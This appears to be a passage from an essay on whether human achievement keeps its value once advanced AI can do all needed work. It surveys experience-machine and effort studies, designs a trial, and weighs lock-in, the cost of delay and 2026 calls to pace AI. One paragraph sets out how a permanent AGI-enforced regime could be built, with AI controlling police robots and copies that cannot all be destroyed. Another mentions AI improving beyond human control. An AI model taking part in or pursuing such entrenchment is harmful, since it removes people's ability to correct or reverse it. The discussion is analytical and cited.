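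It is also unclear what people mean by reality. Most people no longer thought it worth staying out of the machine when their family and friends had gone into machines of their own, which suggests that much of what they valued was the company. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) mentions the users of Second Life, an online world, who find meaning in simulated experiences. But many of the people they meet there are real, so Second Life offers some of the real company that the machine lacks.

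None of these experiments isolates achievement. A person in the machine loses real friends and true beliefs as well as real accomplishments. Researchers could try to isolate it by describing two machines that feel exactly the same. In one, the user really works out a proof, and in the other the machine only makes her feel that she has. Everyone she meets is simulated in both, so a preference for the first would be about what she does. *'More than a feeling'* used a similar method with 502 Americans, each of whom read one of four descriptions of a chimpanzee's life. Whether the chimpanzee felt good and whether her life was natural and healthy varied independently across the descriptions.

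People don't always accept the premises of a thought experiment. In Weijers's test of Nozick's original experience machine scenario, 34 per cent of those who refused the machine ignored part of the set-up, for example by worrying that it would break down. In *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, Löhr found this problem in 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality and 39 per cent of the other people who did. It would be better to give people real choices where possible, and researchers can vary effort in a laboratory.

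### Why people work when they don't have to

People usually avoid effort, but they sometimes seek it out, and they often value things more for having worked on them. Michael Inzlicht, Amitai Shenhav and Christopher Olivola called this the "effort paradox" in 2018. The avoidance is well documented. Popular Science's *Study confirms that thinking hard is unpleasant* describes an analysis of 170 earlier studies, with 4,670 participants from 29 countries and 358 tasks, which found that people generally disliked mental effort. Erik Bijleveld, one of the researchers, says that employees and students often choose challenging work, but that it would be wrong to conclude they enjoy thinking hard.

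If people choose something they don't enjoy, they may be getting something besides pleasure from it. *Effortful leisure is a source of meaning in everyday life* (Campbell, Depow and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies with 2,569 people. In the first, 1,145 people rated effortful leisure as more meaningful than easy leisure but less enjoyable. This supports Bradford's argument from hobbies, but effortful hobbies also tend to involve clubs, skills and friends, so the effort may not be what makes them meaningful.

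People also overvalue what they make themselves, which Michael Norton, Daniel Mochon and Dan Ariely called the IKEA effect in 2012. People who had assembled a plain storage box bid 78 cents for it on average, compared with 48 cents from people given an identical box ready-made. The difference disappeared when people failed to finish or had to take their work apart, so effort alone wasn't enough to produce it. This finding is awkward for perfectionists who think a blameless failure is as good as a success.

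*A computational account of why more valuable goals seem to require more* notes that some psychologists explain such results as self-justification, in which people who have worked hard for something persuade themselves that it was worth the trouble. On this view, people bid an extra 30 cents for a box because they need to avoid feeling foolish. But people who had noticed a real value in making things would also bid more, so the bids can't show which explanation is right.

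People who choose hard tasks may not find them hard. In the experiments in *The role of objective and subjective effort costs in voluntary task choice*, participants strongly preferred an easy task, but some occasionally picked a harder one, especially when it might bring a larger reward. How much the harder task slowed participants down helped predict who would choose it. A study that counted only how often people chose a hard piece of music would make a virtuoso violinist seem to love difficulty, even if she found the piece easy.

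Even unpaid effort can have several explanations. A quarter of the participants in *Modeling Dynamic Allocation of Effort in a Sequential Task Using Discounting Models* kept sorting numbers when it earned them no extra money. When asked why, participants said that the task was interesting, that they didn't want to sit waiting with nothing to do, or that they wanted to stay in practice. Others may have hoped to impress the experimenter.

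According to *Interest and effort in learning and performance*, people mainly avoid unnecessary or wasted effort rather than effort itself. If advanced AI could do all necessary work, all human effort would be unnecessary in one sense, which could make people less willing to take on challenges by choice. But a climber who turns down a helicopter ride to the summit doesn't think her effort is wasted. We need to find out what people count as wasted effort, and in particular whether they still work hard after learning that a machine could have done the job.

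*Effort produces after-effects costly for others but valued for self* reports the one experiment relevant to whether helping someone makes effort seem worthwhile. It compared people working for their own reward with people working for someone else's. Effort made their own reward seem more valuable afterwards, but made the other person's seem less valuable. This hardly refutes Lederman's view that service is good in itself, because earning a small payment for another participant isn't much like nursing a patient. The researchers suggest repeating the experiment with friends and relatives as beneficiaries.

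People may also learn to like effort. *The pleasure of effort* describes experiments in which children and rats worked longer at a task if they had previously been rewarded for doing something hard rather than something easy. If this is how most people come to like hard work, children who got everything without effort might never learn to like it. In that case, we couldn't use a survey of adults today to find out what their grandchildren will want. But this wouldn't show that effort is worthless, since people also have to learn to like good books.

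The averages also hide large differences between people. *Meaningfulness of Effort*, by Campbell, Joanne Chung and Inzlicht, reports five studies of 3,323 people, including students and military veterans. Some people consistently find more meaning in effort than others, and they tend to be industrious in general. A world without necessary work might therefore suit some people and depress others.

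### Do people know what they value?

Asking people what they value is simpler, but their answers can be too broad to show which part of an activity matters to them. In 2021 the Pew Research Center asked nearly 19,000 adults in 17 rich economies what made their lives meaningful. In the typical country, 38 per cent mentioned family and 25 per cent mentioned their work. Someone who says "my job" might mean the pay, the colleagues, the patients or the skill, and we need to tell these apart.

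In a 2025 Pew survey of 5,023 Americans, 53 per cent expected AI to make people worse at thinking creatively and 16 per cent expected it to make them better. About three-quarters thought AI should play no part in advising people about their faith in God. These answers suggest that people want to keep some activities for themselves, but surveys like this don't show whether they would still feel that way after using a machine that gave excellent advice.

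People may not know their own values well enough to answer such questions. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) argue this in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, in a discussion of what goals to give a superintelligent machine. They imagine a genie who will return in fifty years and enforce whatever moral principles you give it, literally and for ever, throughout the universe. If you ask for as much pleasure as possible, it might fill the universe with tiny minds that repeat one blissful moment. If you ask for no suffering, it might painlessly kill everyone. If you ask it to satisfy everyone's desires, it could rewire people to want only to lie on the ground.

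Most people dislike all these outcomes, so they must care about more than each simple rule allows for. Muehlhauser and Helm think the problem is more than a failure to find the right words. In one experiment, researchers showed men two photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. They then asked each man to explain his choice while looking at the photograph he had picked, but sometimes they secretly gave him the other one. Few of the men noticed the swap. The rest readily explained why they had preferred the face they had rejected, and some praised the woman's smile when the woman they had picked looked solemn.

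They also describe a patient whose brain hemispheres surgeons had disconnected. Researchers showed the word "walk" only to his right hemisphere, and he got up and left. When they asked him why, he answered with his left hemisphere, which hadn't seen the word, and said he wanted a drink from the fridge.

A few seconds' choice between strangers' faces matters far less than a choice of career, and Chu would notice if someone replaced work on percolation with a different career. Muehlhauser and Helm also cite experiments in which smells or a feeling of cleanliness altered people's moral judgements, but psychologists have since had trouble repeating many results of that kind. The swapped photographs still give reason for caution about the experience-machine studies, because people who invent reasons for choosing a face could also invent reasons for choosing reality. Weijers used people's explanations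 to decide who had ignored the story, and Rowland used them to argue that seven of the eight people who chose the machine had misunderstood the question or ticked the wrong box.

Muehlhauser and Helm add that the brain seems to value things in more than one way. One system repeats whatever brought rewards before, while another plans by predicting the results of possible actions. The two can favour different actions, as when a retired baker keeps waking at four although he has no reason to get up. They suggest that people's considered values might lie in the planning system and be more consistent than their behaviour. That was speculative in 2012, but the distinction is useful because a person who goes on striving in a world without necessary work might value achievement or might be striving out of habit.

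Muehlhauser and Helm suggest looking for what people would want if they knew more and had more of the desires they wish they had. For example, if Mary wants cake but wishes she didn't, a machine designed to serve her well shouldn't automatically bake her one. They admit that nobody knows whose values to start from, how to work out what people would want, or how far different people would come to agree. Evidence can't remove these problems, but it could show how much people's answers about what they want change when they learn more.

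### A trial with eight groups

A trial could use a real task that takes an hour. Suppose researchers pay volunteers to type up old handwritten letters from an archive, and randomly vary three things:

- The letters are either clear or so faded that reading them takes real effort.
- Either a program will type up any letter the volunteer leaves, or the archive has ruled out using one.
- Either a historian is waiting for the letters, or she already has copies and nobody needs new ones.

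Each of the three has two versions, which gives eight groups. The study includes the archive's rule because few people today would believe that no machine could read a letter. The volunteers also have to believe that the historian exists, so ideally she would be a real person and would meet them.

Afterwards, each volunteer can go home with full pay, or accept less and do another letter of the same kind. The amount they give up shows how much they want to do it. Real money matters because people's actual choices can differ from what they say they would do. In *What we say and what we do*, people who could keep money by letting another person receive electric shocks kept more when the shocks were real than when they only imagined the situation.

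Researchers should ask people how much they enjoy something, separately from measuring what they will pay for it. In one experiment from *Wanting without enjoying*, 45 people chose between watching videos alone and sharing the experience with a partner. They gave up an average of 0.7 cents each time to share, and also rated how much they enjoyed the videos. Measuring both lets researchers see when people pay for something they enjoy no more than the alternative.

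At the end, the researchers could offer to run the program on every letter left in the archive. The table shows the result we would expect if people valued only one thing.

| What people value | Faded letters instead of clear ones | A program will do what they leave | A historian is waiting | Offer to run the program on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The product | No effect | They give up less pay if the historian is waiting | They give up more, unless the program will do it | They accept gladly |
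| Pleasure | They give up less if they dislike the effort | No effect unless it changes their enjoyment | No effect unless it changes their enjoyment | They don't mind |
| Status | No effect in private, more in public | No effect in private, less in public | No effect in private, more in public | They refuse if it makes their work less impressive |
| Difficulty | They give up more | No effect | No effect | They don't mind if they can keep some letters |
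| Being needed | No effect | They give up less if the historian is waiting | They give up more, unless the program will do it | They are sorry to see it used |

Comparing the eight groups won't separate people who care about the letters from people who want to be needed, because both have a reason to continue only when the historian wouldn't otherwise get them. The final offer helps distinguish the two, since someone who wants the historian to have her letters should be pleased that a program can finish them by lunchtime. To test whether status motivates the volunteers, the researchers would first keep everyone's work private, then run a second trial in which the volunteers' names appear on the archive's website.

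Most people probably value several of these things, so the real results would be a mixture. The researchers would also have to count everyone they assigned to the faded letters, including those who gave up. If they counted only those who finished, they would be comparing unusually determined readers of faded letters with ordinary readers of clear ones.

The number of volunteers depends on how small an effect the researchers want to be able to detect. They might look for a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, which is usually considered small. The standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. With the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, the approximate formula is:

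people needed = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (size of the effect)²

This gives 784. A more exact calculation with two equal halves gives 786, or about 98 people in each of the eight groups. The groups can be this small because every comparison uses everyone. To see whether difficulty matters, for instance, the researchers compare the 393 people who had faded letters with the 393 who had clear ones.

But 786 people would not be enough to test the explanation about being needed. If that explanation is right, the historian makes a difference only when there is no program, so the researchers must compare her effect without the program to her effect with it. Detecting a difference of 0.2 between those effects takes four times as many people, about 3,140. With 786, they would have less than a one in three chance of detecting it. Testing for her average effect instead would take just as many people, because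 if she added 0.2 without the program and nothing with it, her average effect would be only 0.1.

A trial like this could show that people will pay to do something hard that nobody needs, which would count against the idea that they care only about results. It would be much weaker evidence about a whole life. Spending an hour on a faded letter isn't much like spending four years on a conjecture, and people who enjoy an hour of unneeded work might hate a decade of it. Others might dislike the first hour but later find the work rewarding, since few people enjoy their first hour on the violin. The volunteers would also still have children and colleagues who need them, so the trial wouldn't test how they would feel if nobody did. And a result from a single afternoon might not last, since the early gains in well-being in the American cash trial had faded by the second year.

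### Slower methods

Researchers could learn more by setting up communities where volunteers live for several years with a secure income and machines to do the cooking, cleaning and paperwork. Some communities, chosen at random, could also have teachers, clubs, workshops and regular competitions. This would test whether people take up difficult things mainly when institutions help them to start. The researchers could record what members attempt, how well they do it and how they feel, and ask those who leave why.

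The trial would have to be large because neighbours influence one another. One keen choirmaster could change the lives of a hundred people, so researchers would learn much less from a hundred people in one village than from a hundred in separate places. If 5 per cent of the variation in an outcome lay between communities of 100, the trial would need about six times as many people as one that randomised individuals. To detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, it would need roughly 4,700 people in 47 communities, or 48 for equal numbers of each kind.

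The communities would also attract people who already liked the idea, and everyone in them would know that the outside world still ran on human work. Studying children would be harder. One of the most important questions is whether people who have never had to strive would learn to do so, but children can't volunteer for a study to answer it. Researchers might have to begin with families who had chosen such a life anyway.

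Citizens' panels would be cheaper and would give more direct evidence of what people value after informed reflection. About a hundred people, chosen by lot, could meet over several weekends and question retired nurses, mathematicians, former members of the trial communities, and philosophers who disagree. They would state their views at the beginning, at the end and six months later, since people sometimes change their minds in a friendly group and change them back at home.

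A single panel's conclusions might only reflect the views of whoever chose the speakers. If eight panels heard different speakers and still came to similar views, that would be some evidence that people's values converge when they reflect. If each panel agreed with the last eloquent speaker it had heard, we would learn that a few weekends aren't enough for people to work out what they value. Either way, we would learn what the panels want after some thought, and they could all be wrong about what is good for them.

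Researchers also need to compare people's values across cultures. De Brigard and Weijers began with students at English-speaking universities. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends this by arguing that they only wanted to challenge philosophers' assumptions about people's intuitions. That seems fair for their purpose, but anyone choosing a future for humanity needs to know what people in other cultures think.

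The answers are likely to differ between societies. Science in Poland's *Not everyone wants to be 'happy', study finds* reports research led by the psychologist Kuba Kryś on nearly 20,000 people in 61 countries. Wanting as much happiness as possible was much more typical of wealthy, educated, democratic societies than of others. An experience machine might therefore appeal less in many of the places where people haven't been asked about it.

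Kryś's team used questionnaires, but researchers can also repeat an experiment in many countries. In *Cross-cultural consistency and relativity in the enjoyment of thinking versus doing* (2019), researchers at 12 sites in 11 countries randomly assigned 2,557 people either to entertain themselves with their own thoughts or to do something ordinary, such as reading or watching television. In every country, the people given an activity enjoyed themselves more. The study did not test achievement, but the letters trial could use the same method, with letters from each country's own archives. The trial would need some changes, because an hour's pay means more to some people than to others, and volunteers in some places might think it rude to leave while a historian was waiting.

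## Should the transition wait until we know what we value?

Whether to wait depends on what people would lose through the delay, what they would do differently if they knew more, and how much we want to know first. A trial community that runs for several years would not help someone who will die of cancer within a year. If advanced AI could cure her, she could fairly object to anyone who held it back to see what the volunteers chose to do.

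### How much would we need to know?

A full theory of value would include everything that is good in itself and a way to weigh those goods against each other. Philosophers have looked for one since Aristotle, and hedonists and perfectionists still disagree about whether achievement is good in itself. In an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the moral philosopher William MacAskill said he had "no clue what that good society looks like". If the transition has to wait for a full theory, it will probably never happen. Nobody could even tell when the theory was complete, because a hedonist wouldn't accept a perfectionist's claim that it was.

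Ranking the main options takes much less than a complete theory of value. A society choosing between automating everything and reserving some useful work for people needs to know which would be better, but not why or by how much. People with different theories might agree on the choice. If life without needed work made people miserable, a hedonist would want to reserve some work, and a perfectionist might too.

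We need to know even less about what we value to avoid the worst mistakes. Someone who has no idea whether achievement is good in itself can still see that it would be reckless to remove the desire to achieve from every child, because nobody would be left who wanted to restore it.

We can therefore reasonably insist on knowing enough to avoid the worst mistakes, at least before any irreversible step, but not on having a full theory of what we value. People already know some of what they need to avoid those mistakes. It is harder to decide whether to wait for a better ranking of the options, because research could improve the ranking but would take time.

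### Choices that nobody can reverse

Knowledge is most valuable just before lock-in, a choice about the future that later people cannot reverse. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any mental work a person can, would make extreme kinds of lock-in technically feasible. Under their definition, which MacAskill discusses in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), a feature of society becomes locked in when people go from being notably uncertain how it will turn out in the long run to being much less so. This is broader than being unable to reverse a choice, because it includes rulers who could change course but never will, and MacAskill considers these some of the central cases.

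Laws, religions and empires have always come and gone, but AGI could allow some to last for ever. It could remove two limits on past rulers, who died and couldn't decide exactly what the next generation would believe. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins, although the ball always settles in one slot.

He describes how a world government might make its constitution permanent. The government would train an AGI to understand and enforce the constitution, and give it control over military and police robots. It would keep copies of the AGI in many places so that nobody could destroy them all. As newer systems learned and changed, it would reload the original to check that they still followed the same rules. Such a constitution could permanently ban human surgeons or permanently reserve surgery for them, and either might be a terrible mistake.

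Temporary power could lead to a permanent choice. A government that could secure its power for ten years might use that time to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. The last real chance to prevent a permanent choice could therefore come well before anyone is able to make one.

Automation itself can be reversed. A hospital that had replaced its surgeons with machines could train new surgeons, although this would take years and some patients would suffer during the training. Setting machines to enforce a rule forever and redesigning what people want are more dangerous steps. Lock-in is a much stronger reason to delay those steps than to delay automation.

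### A good future that misses most of its value

A locked-in mistake need not look like a disaster. In MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, a series of essays on the long-run future, the central distinction is between surviving and flourishing. Surviving is the chance that humanity avoids a catastrophe such as extinction this century. Flourishing is how good the future is if it does, compared with the best that people could feasibly achieve. Counting a catastrophe as roughly zero:

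expected value = chance of surviving × value of the future if we survive

MacAskill assumes an 80 per cent chance that we avoid catastrophe and that the future, if we do, would be 10 per cent as good as the best possible one, which he says is close to his own view. The expected value is then 8 per cent of the best future. Removing every risk of catastrophe would raise it to 10 per cent, a gain of 2 percentage points. Leaving the risks as they are but making the surviving futures as good as possible would raise it to 80 per cent, a gain of 72 points, 36 times as much.

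The argument depends on the 10 per cent figure, which seems very low. MacAskill defends it in *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay written with Fin Moorhouse, by describing a "common-sense utopia". A hundred billion people live wonderfully happy lives, free to do nearly anything that doesn't harm others. They have ended war and restored the natural world, and hardly any animals suffer. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this future could still miss most of what was possible because of a flaw its inhabitants never noticed.

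One of their examples is a mistake about well-being. A civilisation might fill the future with "happiness machines" that feel constant bliss but have no autonomy and never grow. On an objective-list theory, almost everything of value would be missing. The opposite mistake is also possible, because if conscious experience is all that matters, a future full of striving and achievement would waste resources that could have supported far more bliss. The argument is therefore a reason to find out more before creating either kind of future on an enormous scale, not a reason to reserve work for people.

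One suggestion is that a future's value may be the product of many factors rather than their sum. For example, if a society scores 70 per cent on each of five factors, its average is 70 per cent, but the product is only 17 per cent. This explains how a world could seem good in every respect and still fall far short of the best possible. Multiplication doesn't fit achievement very well, though. If achievement were one of the factors, a world with none of it would be worth nothing, however much love and understanding it contained. That is hard to believe, so achievement is more likely to be one good to add to the others.

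MacAskill and Moorhouse say that one future is more than twice as good as another if a 50 per cent chance of the first and a 50 per cent chance of extinction is better than a guarantee of the second. By this measure, if the common-sense utopia has only 10 per cent of the best future's value, a gamble with an 11 per cent chance of the best future and an 89 per cent chance of extinction would be better than a guarantee of that utopia. They admit that their view isn't intuitively obvious, and they add that a gamble can be better in this sense and still be wrong to take. But someone who finds the gamble absurd has a good reason to doubt the 10 per cent figure.

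They also do not ask everyone to wait for the right theory. MacAskill says people should assume they have almost no idea what the best futures would be like, and thinks committing to one vision now would be a great mistake. He thinks the strongest objection to his own argument is that it is hard to do anything useful about flourishing.

### Would people notice what they had lost?

People might not notice a serious loss, or complain about it, if their desires change to fit what they can get. Jon Elster's book *Sour Grapes* (1983) made Aesop's fable, in which a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour, a standard example of such "adaptive preferences". After the transition, people who could no longer do needed work might similarly decide that it had never been worth much.

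Technology could produce the same result much more thoroughly. MacAskill expects the subjects of a future dictator would probably support him sincerely, because someone would have designed them to. He thinks the same method could lock in a society's values even without a dictator. Parents might choose children who would be happy in the world they were born into, and those children would never miss achievement.

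Contentment after the transition would therefore be poor evidence that people had lost nothing. But adaptation also weakens the case for keeping things as they are, because people who have to work have good reason to persuade themselves that work is good for them. The nurse who can't imagine being happy without patients may be right, or she may have learned to like the only life available to her.

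People could best compare life with and without advanced AI if they had lived both ways for years and nobody had deliberately altered their desires. Very few people can meet these conditions before the transition, and long afterwards their memories of the earlier life would be less reliable. This is a stronger reason to make the change gradually, and keep asking people about it as it happens, than to delay its start.

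### What a delay would cost

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares the transition to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects a safe superintelligence to cure diseases and reverse ageing. He considers only the interests of people already alive.

Suppose they have 40 years left on average. If the transition goes well, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives them about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Going ahead now then increases their life expectancy when:

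(1 − chance that everyone dies) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any chance of disaster below about 97 per cent.

The formula compares going ahead now with never going ahead. Waiting may be better if researchers can make AI safer in the meantime. A short wait is enough if safety improves very fast, and waiting achieves little if it barely improves, so the longest delays make sense at rates in between. Even then, the best delay in Bostrom's model is usually less than ten years, unless the risk starts very high and falls slowly.

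The model probably overestimates how many people would die during a short delay. It treats the risk of death as constant, so if people have 40 years left on average, one in 40 dies each year. The actual rate is 170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year, which is roughly one person in 130, because most people alive today are not old. With a realistic spread of ages, the best delay would be somewhat longer.

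Waiting would also harm some people more than others. Bostrom points out that old, sick and poor people should generally prefer an earlier transition than people who are healthy and comfortable. This is a problem for anyone who wants to wait for the sake of achievement. A successful mathematician of 30 could easily wait five years to find out what her work was worth, but a retired cleaner with heart failure might die before then, and she may never have found much achievement in her job.

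In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Haggstrom, who is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he turns 65, is one of the existing people whose interests Bostrom weighs. In the online discussion of the paper, a critic complains that the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. The reply is that this way of counting could be one part of a more plausible view, like one group in a parliament. Bostrom says in the introduction that anyone trying to identify the best date would have to consider other important factors too.

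Bostrom's model leaves out what people might learn about their values during a delay. It assumes that life after the transition is equally good however long people prepare for it, so safety is the only benefit of waiting. His results therefore show what people would lose by waiting, but not whether time to study achievement would be worth that loss.

The answer looks very different if we also count people who don't exist yet. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many people could live around the stars of our supercluster of galaxies, and calculated that each second of delay in settling it loses the potential for more than ten trillion lives. Even so, a delay of a few decades loses only a minute fraction of the total, because galaxies last for billions of years. Bostrom concluded that, on a utilitarian view that counts every possible life, reducing existential risk by one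 percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years.

He treats anything that would permanently and drastically curtail humanity's potential as an existential risk, and a locked-in mistake about values could do that. By the same arithmetic, making the whole future 1 per cent better would also justify a delay of millions of years. Someone who accepts this should be willing to wait for a great deal of research, but someone who cares mainly about people alive today should not. Much of the dispute about delay is therefore about how much future people's interests should count.

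Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that faster technological development can reduce the total risk of catastrophe over the long run, because people spend less time at each dangerous stage and a richer society is willing to give up more for safety.

### What is an answer worth?

The value of information is how much better a decision is likely to turn out if we learn something before making it. We can calculate this for achievement using invented numbers.

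Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that needed achievement is irreplaceable, meaning that neither chosen challenges nor anything else can make up for its loss. A society can either automate everything or reserve some work for people. The best result is worth 100:

| Design | If needed achievement is irreplaceable (30%) | If it is replaceable (70%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation | 80 | 100 | 94 |
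| Some work reserved for people | 100 | 95 | 96.5 |

Reserving work for people loses 5 points if it turns out to be unnecessary, since people do some things worse than machines would. Full automation loses 20 points if needed achievement turns out to be irreplaceable. Without further research, reserving work is therefore the better choice, even though needed achievement is probably replaceable. Full automation is better only if the chance of irreplaceability is below 20 per cent.

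If people knew the answer for certain, they would always choose the right design and get 100 points. They can already expect 96.5, so perfect knowledge adds 3.5. If each year of delay subtracts 0.5 points, it would be worth waiting up to seven years for that knowledge.

No study of human values will be perfect. Suppose one gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time, whichever answer is right, and people do what it recommends:

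- It correctly finds achievement irreplaceable with probability 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and people get 100.
- It wrongly finds it irreplaceable with probability 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, and people get 95.
- It wrongly finds it replaceable with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, and people get 80.
- It correctly finds it replaceable with probability 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and people get 100.

The expected value is 98.1. The study adds 1.6 points, which justifies a delay of 3.2 years. A study that was right less than about 63 per cent of the time would add nothing, because even if it found achievement replaceable, people would still be too unsure to risk full automation.

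These results depend heavily on how bad the mistake would be. On MacAskill and Moorhouse's scale, a fall from 100 to 80 means it would be worth accepting a 20 per cent risk of extinction to avoid the loss. Few pessimists would go that far, so 95 may be a fairer figure than 80. And if people could notice the mistake, bring needed work back and recover most of what they had lost, the 80 might become 98.

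| Full automation if needed achievement is irreplaceable | Best choice without research | Perfect knowledge adds | A study that is right 80% of the time adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | Reserve work (96.5) | 3.5, or 7 years | 1.6, or 3.2 years |
| 95 | Automate fully (98.5) | 1.5, or 3 years | 0.5, or 1 year |
| 98, because people can correct the mistake | Automate fully (99.4) | 0.6, or 1.2 years | Nothing |

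The study adds nothing in the last row, where people can correct the mistake, because no result would change the decision. They should automate fully unless the chance that achievement is irreplaceable is above 71 per cent, and even a finding that it is irreplaceable would raise that chance only from 30 to 63 per cent.

The estimated loss of 0.5 for each year of delay may be too low. If 62 million people die each year, about 0.75 per cent of those now alive miss the transition for every year it is delayed. With a loss of 0.75 a year, perfect knowledge in the first row would be worth a delay of less than five years, and the 80 per cent study would be worth just over two.

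A study that took five years to be right 80 per cent of the time would therefore not be worth waiting for in any row of the table. It might still be well worth doing, because the machines that would make human work unnecessary don't exist yet, and research done before they do delays nobody's treatment. A delay would need to be justified only for research still unfinished when the machines were ready.

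Some of the best research may have to wait until AGI exists. Bostrom suggests moving quickly until AGI is available and then pausing briefly before deploying it widely, because safety researchers will learn fastest once they can examine the real system. Research on achievement could also advance fastest then, because volunteers could live with machines that did everything better than they did, instead of having to imagine it.

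Bostrom also models safety tests, and finds that the best plan is to go ahead early if the tests keep going well and later if they don't, rather than choose a date in advance. The tests in his model are good at picking out clearly terrible systems, but can't reliably tell a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. Studies of values may well be similar, more useful for avoiding the worst mistakes than for ranking two fairly good designs. As he says of safety tests, their value also depends on whether the people in charge will act on the results. A government that had decided to automate everything, whatever the trial communities showed, would have no reason to wait for the results.

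### Experiences people can't judge beforehand

The philosopher L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) gives a reason to doubt that waiting could teach people enough. Paul imagines someone who could become a vampire. Her friends have all done it and say they love it, but she can't know what it is like until she tries it. Becoming a vampire would also change what she cares about, so she can't decide just by asking whether it would satisfy her current desires. Paul thinks some real decisions, such as whether to have a first child, are similar.

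Living in a post-instrumental world may be another case. Chu can picture a free afternoon, but perhaps not a life in which nobody has ever needed her to prove anything. The trial communities would give volunteers a better idea of that life, but would also change them. If they came out praising idleness, their friends couldn't tell whether idleness was good or had only changed what the volunteers valued.

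This is a good reason not to expect perfect knowledge, and it shortens the delay that any study could justify. In the first row of the table, a study that was right only 65 per cent of the time would add less than 0.2 points, enough to justify a delay of about four months. But Paul's argument is mainly about what an experience is like for the person who has it. Just trying the new life can't settle the separate question of whether achievement has value apart from how it feels.

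Paul's argument also doesn't show that people should go ahead. If they can't judge a new way of life until they have tried it, they have good reason to try it in a way that lets them come back. Becoming a parent or a vampire, as in Paul's examples, can't be undone, but a society might be able to return to its old way of life if it kept training surgeons.

### Rivals who don't wait

All this assumes that someone can decide for everyone whether to wait. In practice, a country or company that paused AI development to study achievement might only leave the decision to a rival that didn't.

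Suppose, in the same example, that finding out for certain takes three years, and that the delay loses 1.5 points. Just before the research finishes, a rival may permanently impose full automation on everyone. If it does, people get 94 points instead of 100, before subtracting the 1.5 for the delay. Waiting is then better than reserving work immediately only if the chance of that happening is below one in three. A society that reserved work at once might not be safe from rivals either, because it would give up some efficiency that they kept.

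MacAskill describes the problem as a prisoner's dilemma. The United States and China might both prefer to go slowly, but each has a reason to speed up if the other slows down. According to a summary of the philosopher Toby Ord's views in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, if AI began to improve itself rapidly, the first laboratory to reach that point could get many effective years ahead, which would make everyone race harder.

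MacAskill and Ord both see some hope of agreement. MacAskill thinks most leaders would dislike an economy that doubled in size every six months, since they could easily lose power. He also expects each country to find out quickly if the other cheats, and cooperation is much easier when each side can respond to the other's actions. Ord expects governments to take the danger more seriously once they can see it in existing systems.

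One of MacAskill's proposals is to gain time by reserving work for people. International rules meant to preserve jobs, such as requiring people to supervise robots' tasks, could delay a fully automated economy. This might also ease Tasioulas's worry that people in protected jobs would feel their work was pointless. A supervisor who knew her job was giving everyone time to decide could reasonably think it had a purpose, at least for a few years.

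But enforcing a delay could create the problem it was supposed to prevent. Bostrom warns that, among other risks, a pause might move the work to less scrupulous countries or secret military programmes, or turn into a permanent ban that nobody intended. Preventing this would take a powerful system of control, which might push the world towards totalitarianism. A body strong enough to stop AI development everywhere while philosophers deliberated might also be strong enough to lock in its own values afterwards.

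### Did anyone in 2026 ask for time to reflect?

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 people signed it, and OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. The signatories believed their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than anyone could understand or control. They said society might need to buy time to address emerging risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight.

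They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stresses that their letter was not a call for a pause. Fortune (2026) quotes their view that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace progress deliberately, and they wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop them. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), people building the technology increasingly agreed that it might soon have to slow down, but that no laboratory could risk doing so alone.

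Governments could already delay individual models. Fortune reports that export controls made Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 unavailable for several weeks, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found similar capabilities in it. These delays were also about security, and nobody was using them to study what people valued.

An earlier campaign went further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence. *AISN 65 Measuring Automation and Superintelligence* describes the campaign's 2025 letter, which came from the Future of Life Institute and had over 50,000 signatories. The ban would be lifted only with broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be developed safely and strong public support. The second condition leaves room for values, since people could refuse their support because they wanted to go on being needed, but they could also give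 it without having thought about achievement.

*The Pacing of the Frontier*, by thezvi, reproduces a response to the July letter that comes closest to giving a reason for slowing down based on values. The response mentions a future that contains some good things but has less than 5 per cent of the value of a truly great one, because a wiser civilisation could have obtained far more. This is MacAskill's worry about flourishing in brief. The response's more pressing reason for slowing down is to stop AI from killing a lot of people, and it also calls for better ways to understand what happens inside AI models. It doesn't mention achievement or any research on it.

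It makes sense to put safety first, because people have to survive to achieve anything, and a request for time to study human values would be much harder to turn into a treaty. Politics may also be too slow to act on such a request. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei, who runs Anthropic, compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. He was writing about AI laws, which are simpler than the question of what gives life meaning.

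But people who want time to reflect may not need a separate delay. If governments agreed to slow AI for two years for safety, researchers could study achievement during those two years without causing any more deaths. They would need volunteers, funding and a plan for the trial communities before the pause began, because nobody is likely to extend it for them.

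## Could the choice of values be left open instead?

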